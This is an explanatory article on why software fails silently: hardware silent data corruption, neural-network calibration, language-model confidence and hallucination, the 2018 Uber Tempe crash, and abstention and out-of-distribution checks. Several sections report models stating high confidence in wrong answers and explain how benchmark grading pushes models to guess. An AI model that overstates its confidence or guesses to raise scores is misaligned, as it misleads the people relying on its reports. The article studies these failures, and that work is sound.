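# Why software can be confidently wrong, and why known edge cases are hard to fix

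## What is the difference between a failure a system flags and one it does not?

A computer system fails when it delivers something other than what its function requires. In a flagged failure, the system signals the problem by raising an alarm, requesting help, withholding an answer or stopping safely. In a silent failure, it gives no signal, and the wrong output looks correct. For example, a bathroom scale with a weak battery may flag the failure by showing a battery symbol and no weight. It may also fail silently by showing a weight four kilos too low, which the person standing on it will probably believe.

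The distinction comes from the study of dependable computing and is older than today's machine learning. It matters a great deal for learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learned image classifier returns an answer for every picture, including pictures unlike anything in its training, unless its designers give it a way to decline.

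### Faults, errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

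Suppose a programmer types the wrong pounds-to-kilograms conversion factor into a program that calculates drug doses. That mistake is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years if every clinic enters weights in kilograms. When a clinic enters a weight in pounds, the program stores the wrong weight in memory, which is an error. If it then prints a wrong dose, it has failed, but if the doctor cancels the prescription first, the error disappears without causing a failure. Machine-learning researchers use "error" more loosely, for any wrong output, and the usual error counts and rates follow that sense.

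In this scheme, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so a problem can spread far from where it began. Failure is also defined by the system's function, not its written specification. A program can therefore meet its specification and still fail in a rare situation that the specification left out. Avizienis and colleagues accept that, as a result, people may recognise some failures only afterwards, from the consequences, and may dispute whether they were failures at all.

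The 2004 taxonomy also sorts failures by detectability. Many systems check their service as they deliver it. If a check detects a loss of service and sends a warning, the failure is signalled; otherwise it is unsignalled. These checks can miss real failures or raise false alarms. The term "silent failure" has two meanings. In the 2004 taxonomy, it means that a system delivers nothing at all, as when a computer on a network stops sending messages. More recent work on processors and AI systems uses "silent" for wrong results that arrive without a warning, which is now the more common meaning. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in the infrastructure that serves large language models, distinguishes "loud" failures, such as crashes and timeouts, from "silent" ones, in which the server returns its normal success code and passes every health check even though the task has gone wrong.

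Engineers would like every failure to be signalled, and the fail-stop processor is a classic design for this. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects of that failure become visible. In *Byzantine Generals in Action*, Schneider gives such a processor three properties. It halts instead of passing on a wrong result, which keeps the error from spreading. Other processors can detect that it has halted, so the rest of the system can respond. A fixed part of its storage survives the failure and remains accessible to the other processors, so they can resume from what was saved. Both works treat the fail-stop processor as an ideal that real machines approximate, and the 1983 design is meant to behave this way "with high probability".

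### Processors that return wrong answers

For a long time programmers could treat ordinary chips as if they met that ideal. Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues (2021) called this assumption a fiction in *Cores that don't count*. In a large fleet of servers, they had found "mercurial" cores (the units of a processor that execute instructions) that had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally computed wrong results. Often the wrong result was the only symptom. Because a defect may be in one component that only some instructions use, a small change to a program could make it much more or much less reliable on the same machine.

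*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a storage application at Alibaba Cloud that kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksum, a short number computed from data so that later damage can be detected. After weeks of debugging, engineers traced the mismatches to a processor that sometimes calculated the checksum incorrectly. Because the fault was in the check, the application raised alarms about data that may have been intact. At Meta, by contrast, a database lost files without an alarm because one machine occasionally computed a file's size as zero.

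Wang and colleagues at Alibaba ran 633 test programs on more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every ten thousand produced silent corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher estimate from Google of about ten in ten thousand, with a range from roughly three to nineteen across eleven hardware platforms. On two of those platforms, known bad chips produced a median of about one incorrect output per 1,200 hours of checking. Both prevalence figures count only chips that a test has caught. Mitra and colleagues call theirs a lower bound, and Wang and colleagues found defects that their test programs could not detect.

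The two companies differ more sharply on when they find the bad chips. Alibaba caught about 90% of its known cases before the machines entered production. On one large Google platform, testing before deployment caught 12% of the defective machines, and the rest were found later. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Alibaba's covers three rounds of testing and only chips that corrupt data silently, while Google's covers a few days of tests after installation and every kind of manufacturing defect. At both companies, some defective chips passed the tests and were put into use.

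### Terms for learned software and for driving

A defective chip is a physical fault in one device. Learned software, such as the software in a driverless car, can fail even when every chip works. One cause is an edge case, a rare situation that the system's design, rules or training data cover badly, such as a sofa lying in the fast lane. Another is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use, as when a company trains a driving model in Phoenix and uses it in a city with snow.

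The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is approved to operate. It limits distribution shift but doesn't eliminate edge cases, since a sofa can still fall off a van in fine weather on an approved road.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives within set conditions, and the person must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system, the kind in robotaxis, drives within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for) and must reach a safe state without a human taking the wheel. A Level 5 system would do the same wherever a person could drive.

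The effect of a silent failure depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch errors whether or not the car signals them. At Level 3, safety depends on the car's request to take over, because the person may have stopped watching. A Level 4 car has no driver to alert, but it may stop or request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives advice while the car keeps driving itself. If its software cannot identify a sofa in the road and the car slows and requests assistance, the failure is flagged. If the software mistakes the sofa for a shadow, the car continues at full speed and nobody learns of the error until the car hits the sofa.

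### The argument in four premises

The case for treating silent failures as a problem of their own can be set out in four premises.

1. A system can err with no internal sign of it. The processors settle this for hardware. For learned software the premise is at least plausible from the design: a model's confidence, the score it attaches to its own output, comes out of the same computation as the output, so whatever corrupts one may corrupt the other. How far confidence in fact matches accuracy is a question of calibration.

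2. A flag permits recovery. "Permits" is deliberately weak. A warning does nothing by itself, and someone or something must be able to act on it in time.

3. Knowing of a failure does not suffice to remove it. Google sends a small, hand-picked share of its suspect chips back to the vendors, and Mitra and colleagues found that in 36% of those cases the vendor could not make the chip misbehave at all. In another 10% the vendor knew what its tests were missing and had still not managed to write one that worked. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, examined 100 defective servers at Google, and only one of them reproduced its errors when they tested single instructions. The others needed longer sequences, up to whole programs, because the same instruction with the same inputs could come out right or wrong depending on what the chip had just been doing.

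4. Rare cases add up to enough risk to matter. One bad chip in a thousand is a small proportion, but an operator with a million chips has a thousand bad ones. The same sum applies on the road. Imagine ten thousand kinds of odd situation, each of which a car meets once in ten million miles. The car will then meet one or another of them every thousand miles on average. The figures are invented, but they show how a long tail, very many kinds of situation that are each rare, can make up a notable share of all encounters.

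If all four premises hold, neither a low error count nor a record of prompt repairs is enough to show that a system is safe. Each premise supports a different part of this conclusion. A reader who accepts all but the claim about repair can regard silent failures as a temporary problem, because engineers fix each one after it first comes to light and fewer remain over time. A reader who doubts only the claim about rare cases can agree that repairs are hard but see little reason for concern.

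The hardware evidence only partly supports the premise that known edge cases are hard to fix. Google takes a chip out of service as soon as it finds the chip defective, which solves the problem for that machine. The class of defect is harder to eliminate, because the next batch of chips may have it and still pass the same tests. Replacing a faulty copy of a program doesn't help, because every copy contains the same fault, but a single correction, if it works, fixes every copy at once. Finding that correction may be hard, partly because most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive," according to Avizienis and colleagues. Such faults are triggered only by intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and which engineers struggle to reproduce.

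### What a flag is worth

A short formula shows how much depends on flags. Let *e* be the number of errors a system makes, *d* its detection rate, meaning the share of those errors that its checks flag, and *r* the share of flagged errors from which someone or something recovers. The system flags *ed* errors, and *edr* of them end in recovery. The number left over is

*u* = *e*(1 − *dr*).

The remainder consists of *e*(1 − *d*) silent errors and *ed*(1 − *r*) errors that the system flagged to no avail. The product *dr* corresponds to what Avizienis and colleagues call coverage, the probability that a protective technique works given that an error has occurred.

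Suppose system A makes 100 errors per million decisions and flags 95 of them, while system B makes 20 and flags none.

| System | Errors per million | Silent | Flagged, not recovered | Total unrecovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with *r* = 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| A, with *r* = 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| B, whatever *r* is | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

System A errs five times as often as B, but it leaves less damage if more than about 84% of flags lead to recovery. Below that share, A leaves more damage than B, and when only half the flags lead to recovery, it leaves more than two and a half times as much. If *r* were zero, A's flags would prevent no damage, however many errors they caught. The value of a high detection rate therefore depends on what happens after the flag.

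The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. It also ignores false alarms, so a system that flagged every decision would score a perfect *d* but be useless. And it assumes *r* is fixed, though a person answering a hundred alarms an hour will probably handle each one worse than a person answering two.

An operator who counts only logged failures will see 95 for system A and none for system B, and may well conclude that B is flawless. To learn *e* and *d*, the operator needs an independent way to find out which decisions were wrong. The same bias affects whole industries. According to *FailureAtlas*, silent failures are under-represented in issue trackers and reliability figures because most deployments cannot detect them.

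### Is the distinction only one of degree?

The definitions allow for the objection that hardly any failure stays silent to everyone, because a signal belongs to whichever system one has chosen to describe. A silent failure of a chip may therefore be a flagged failure of the data centre around it. Google's defective chips gave no warning, but most of the defective machines on the platform mentioned above were found after deployment: 29% through further testing, 49% through a search for suspicious events in machine health records, and 10% through checks that software teams had built into critical services.

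A flag can come too late, point to the wrong place, or never reach anyone who can act on it. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had used to train language models. In one case a corrupted calculation went unnoticed, and the program crashed some steps later with an error message about mismatched array sizes. The code at the point of the crash was correct, so engineers who followed the message looked for a bug that did not exist. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of a language-model agent system in production, records at least 28 occasions, across 22 incidents, on which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on.

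Both points are right, and the formula can include them. A late or misdirected flag still counts as a flag, but it lowers *r*. If outside observers catch and correct a share *s* of the silent errors, the number left becomes *e*(1 − *dr* − (1 − *d*)*s*). With *s* at one half and *r* still at 0.9, system A leaves 12 errors per million and system B leaves 10. Outside correction has reversed the order of the two systems, which is a reason not to judge a system by its own flags alone.

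Despite this objection, flagged and silent failures still differ in how recovery begins. A flag gives people a signal to start from, but with a silent failure somebody must first suspect that something is wrong, which is slow and expensive. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks hunting for software bugs before they considered the hardware, and Mitra and colleagues note that the cost of finding a defective machine rises steeply the later it is found. A data centre can tolerate such delays because it can often run a computation again. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second. A passenger or another driver may well notice the car's error on the road, but they seldom have the time or the controls to correct it.

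## How can a system be wrong and still report high confidence?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, for example "vehicle", "bicycle" or "pedestrian" for an object in the road. A neural-network classifier usually also reports a confidence in its choice. An operator could treat every answer below, say, 90% as a request for help, but this is useful only to the extent that the confidence reflects how likely the answer is to be correct.

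### How scores become probabilities

The last layer of the network gives every class a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It first raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the probability of class *i*, whose score is *z*ᵢ, as

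*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence.

Suppose a picture of a van gets a score of 2 for "vehicle", 0 for "bicycle" and −1 for "pedestrian". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Because of this division, the probabilities always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows. If it shows a sofa, which has no class on the list, the three classes still share the full 100%.

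Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. If the sofa gets −6, −8 and −9, every class scores far lower than it did for the van, but the differences between the scores are the same, so the confidence is still 84.4%. The confidence measures only how the top class scored relative to the others on the list, so it can be high even when none of them fits.

Many designers add a class called "other". But the network has to learn from examples what belongs in it, and nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up on a road.

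### Calibration and how researchers measure it

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, Guo and colleagues expect 80 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence to be right. A perfectly calibrated system would show this match at every level of confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

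| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 1 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 86% | 10 | 5 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 9 percentage points. The system makes 250 errors. An operator who flags every answer with confidence below 90% will catch 180 of them, a detection rate of 72%, and miss the other 70.

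Even a perfectly calibrated system would make some errors with high confidence. At a mean confidence of 96%, it would get 20 of the 500 answers in the top bin wrong. Calibrated confidence can also be useless for flagging errors. The system gets 75% of its answers right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 75% confidence in every answer, but that confidence would not separate right answers from wrong ones. To flag errors, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as correct on average.

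Guo and colleagues measured calibration in the image and text classifiers of their day. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer network. The larger network was more accurate, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

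Guo and colleagues explain this overconfidence by how networks learn. Training lowers a penalty that depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower the penalty further by raising its confidence in those images, and this higher confidence carries over to new images that it gets wrong. During part of one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, though they did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

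They also found a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best probabilities on a set of held-out examples. This cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network still gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes, but its reported confidence is closer to its actual accuracy.

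The remedy assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. This assumption fails under distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark to measure how shift affects accuracy and calibration, because to their knowledge nobody had rigorously compared the existing methods on that scale. The assumption matters as much now as it did then, but the networks in both papers are dated, and it would be a mistake to apply the 2017 percentages to the vision models in today's cars.

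### Confidence far from the training data

A neural network's confidence can rise as its inputs become less like its training data, when it should fall. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this eventually happens in ReLU networks, a very common kind.

A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it away from the training data in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the gap between the top score and the others grows at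 a constant rate as the multiplier increases. As the gap grows, softmax produces a confidence closer and closer to 100%.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference *D* between the scores and equals 1/(1 + *e*^(−*D*)). A difference of 0.5 gives 62%. If the network has no constants, multiplying the input by ten raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, even though the scaling adds no information about the object. Temperature scaling only shifts the effect to larger inputs. With a temperature of 10, the tenfold input goes back to 62%, but a hundredfold input reaches 99.3%. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence inputs fails as well, because the confidence on these inputs isn't low.

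A network can report high confidence on random noise if the noise is scaled up enough. In tests, a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle reached 99.9% confidence once the pixel values of a typical noise image were multiplied by 8.1. For a network trained on handwritten digits, a factor of 1.5 was enough.

As the paper notes, the theorem does not directly apply to cameras, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so no real image can move away from the data without limit. Experiments are needed to find out how networks behave within that range. When the same animal-and-vehicle network was given pictures of house numbers, which belonged to none of its classes, its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on ordinary test photographs. On noise images it was 82%. The digit network did better, with an average of 46% on noise. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images,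 but often by much less than it should have.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. The animal-and-vehicle network's average confidence on house numbers then dropped from 80% to 26%, with hardly any change in accuracy. But its confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much like the training pictures but belong to different classes. Inputs like these are the hard ones, including for a detector of unfamiliar inputs that relies on this confidence. This is the more worrying result for driving, because an edge case on the road rarely looks like noise and tends to look like an ordinary street with one thing wrong in it.

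### How well calibrated are current language models?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a function called softmax gives each possible next token a probability. A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "95%", is also generated text and may not match the underlying probabilities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites evidence that the stated number can be more reliable than those probabilities in models that developers have adjusted with human feedback. Most recent tests use stated confidence because companies often don't release the underlying probabilities.

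*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time can expect a score of 0.1875.

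Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, did worst, at 0.367. A model can score poorly even if it is usually right. For example, one that is right 80% of the time but always reports complete certainty scores 0.20.

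The Brier score rewards both accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't isolate either. The results by question type are more informative. Some questions were unanswerable in practice, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the stronger models tended to report 25% confidence even though they picked the right option more often than that. They were underconfident, so these systems are not always overconfident.

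Results for a more recent model are less reassuring. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a September 2026 question-answering test in which GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in almost all its answers. In one of the two test conditions, it gave 123 such answers with a mean confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. About 21 were therefore wrong, whereas a well-calibrated model with that confidence would have made about two errors. In the other condition, it gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence and five with less. The reported percentages imply that 26 of those 123 answers were wrong, 22 of them in the high-confidence group, so flagging every answer below 90% would have caught four of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the first condition and mildly overconfident in the second.

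Calibration varies by a similar amount between models on proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs, and errors above 0.4 for several older models. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, its stated confidence was within one percentage point of its actual accuracy. The paper warns against accepting answers from nearly all the other models just because they report high confidence.

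Confidence can also help predict which attempts will succeed even when the stated probabilities are too high or too low on average. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and give each a probability of success. They dropped 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. In about 71% of pairings of a solved conjecture with an unsolved one, the model had given the solved one the higher probability, compared with 50% expected by chance. That ranking is useful but far from reliable, and it would be the same if every probability were twice as high as it should be.

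Stated confidence therefore flags likely errors better for some models and tasks than for others, and a buyer cannot infer how well it does so from a model's accuracy or release date. Most of these models have successors, so the individual scores will soon be out of date.

### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

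Kalai and colleagues trace language models' confident errors to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. It can pick up the patterns in spelling, but it can't work out a birthday from anything else, so it has to have seen that birthday, preferably often. They prove a lower bound on the error rate for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

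The bound on errors includes a term for miscalibration and is strongest when that term is small, so even a calibrated model that always answers must make errors. For example, a calibrated model asked for a birthday it has never seen would give each day a probability of roughly 1 in 365. To answer, it draws one day and prints it, and the printed date looks just like a famous person's birthday that the model has seen a thousand times. The reader never sees the low probability. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are not inevitable, because a model could say "I don't know".

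Models seldom say "I don't know", even after the second stage of training, post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour and try to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the tests used to evaluate models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores will tune it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

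*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions of each test. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't agree with its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain.

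| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The formula sets the break-even point at exactly *t*. Under the 0.75 rule, a model that is 75% sure has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

This arithmetic is hard to dispute, and it explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It explains less well why a model would put 98% on a wrong answer, since stated confidence doesn't affect the score on a test that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, so something in post-training worsened its calibration. The chart doesn't show that the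 grading rule was the cause.

### Replies and follow-up tests

Some wrong answers don't come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point with TruthfulQA, a test in which models repeat common human misconceptions. If a model is 95% sure of a popular falsehood, it will still give that answer under a rule to answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues would probably agree, since they list errors in the training text as a separate cause, but such confident errors limit how much a change in grading can achieve.

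*Innovation* (2026) raises a different problem, this one with the 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala that the 2025 theory grew out of. The 2024 theory defines a "fact" as whatever can occur in the kind of documents the model learns from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination, while a false statement in Wikipedia would not. The 2025 theory avoids this problem by assuming that the training text has no errors, but all real training text has some.

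*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most direct test of the proposal so far. Moon put the scoring rule into the prompt for 12 versions of four openly published models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstains. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain", average abstention rose from 20% to 91%.

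The models reacted to the words "I abstain" and not to the stakes. With the added line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them much more cautious, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. Moon then tested whether the models lacked a usable estimate of their own chances of being correct by supplying one. The prompt gave a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models scored 0.037.

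Applying the threshold outside the model sometimes worked better. A separate program compares a corrected confidence with *t* and withholds the answer if the confidence is lower. At *t* = 0.5, this beat the "I abstain" line when Moon had set the correction on the same questions. When Moon set the correction on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another, the program did worse than the line at *t* = 0.75, so the old assumption behind temperature scaling failed in this new kind of model too.

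These models are small, and larger ones seem to respond more. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues have since run a case study in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a model that always abstains. The tests also don't refute the incentive account. Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to change so that developers will train for them, and a line in a prompt can't show what years of such training would do. The early results that Moon collects are mixed. One group used reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, but its models didn't adjust to it. Another group had more success training a separate model for each penalty.

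### The missing hypothesis in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had computed. Its unusually detailed report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that software can be wrong in a way that has little to do with an inflated confidence score.

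The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) when it detected her, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It tracked her continuously from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along that lane and standing still, alternating |
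| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never chose the class "pedestrian", although it was available. It predicted an object's path partly from the usual goal of objects in its class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. It gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

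The software could have predicted from a person's observed movement that they would cross the road, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, because it dropped an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for more than five seconds, but each new label erased the record of her sideways movement. The software therefore predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, neither of which would have put her in front of the car.

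The software placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop within the system's braking limits. By design, the software then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in a little over 40 metres if it had braked as hard and as quickly as the system permitted.

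The system reported no fault in its sensors or software during the trip, and its first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. The human operator, who was meant to be the safeguard, had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

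The NTSB's timeline gives labels and predicted paths but no probabilities, so we can't tell how confident the software was in any label it gave Herzberg, including "bicycle". The constant relabelling suggests low confidence, if it suggests anything. But the next stage of the software treated the latest label as certain and predicted a path from it, and her actual path was not among the options. A path predictor that has to choose between "standing still" and "moving along the lane" has the same limitation as the classifier with no class for a sofa. Better calibration would have made the probabilities for those two paths more accurate, but it could not have added a third path.

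Uber's repairs fit this diagnosis. The company changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised system would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This estimate is Uber's own and concerns a crash the company had already studied closely.

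## Why do checks built to catch errors miss some of them?

Better calibration cannot expose every error, so engineers add checks that flag anything that looks wrong in a system's inputs, outputs or confidence. Every kind of check relies on an assumption about what errors look like, so it misses errors that don't fit that assumption.

### Abstention below a threshold

The simplest check withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. Chow (1970) derived the best cut-off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of *c*. If the top class has probability *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the system should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *c*, or 90% if *c* is 0.1. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of abstentions. But the proof requires the true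 probabilities, and a neural network produces only estimates.

The trade-off is between coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. (Avizienis and colleagues use "coverage" to mean something else.) The earlier calibration example, in which 250 of 1,000 answers were wrong, gives three points on a risk-coverage curve.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers let through | Risk | Detection rate | Right answers withheld |
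|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 160 | 20% | 36% | 110 |
| 90% | 50% | 70 | 14% | 72% | 320 |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% stops another 90 errors but also withholds another 210 right answers. The last 70 errors get through because the software is as confident in them as in the 430 right answers that also get through.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built a method that lets the user choose a tolerable error rate for the answers a network gives. The method uses labelled held-out examples to find a confidence threshold that meets this rate, with a margin in case those examples happen to be easy. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the network's top five. They could guarantee, with 99.9%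 probability, an error rate of no more than 2% while the network answered almost 60% of the test images. Out of 10,000 images, such a network would leave about 4,000 unanswered and could still make about 120 silent errors on the rest.

The guarantee covers only new images from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the images in the table were foggy, and half the answers still had confidence above 90%, but only 60% of those were correct. Coverage would stay at 50%, so an operator who tracks how often the system abstains would see no change, even though the risk would have risen from 14% to 40%.

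### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores how far an input differs from the training data, regardless of the classifier's answer. The classifier's confidence is a weak score because a network can be very confident about inputs far from its training data, as Hein and colleagues proved. A generative model looks more promising. It learns from the training images how probable any image is, so it should assign a low probability to images unlike them.

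In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found that generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than new images of the kind they were trained on. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on pictures of house numbers. One model needed about 3.5 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.4 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. The effect appeared in three types of generative model and with several other pairs of image sets.

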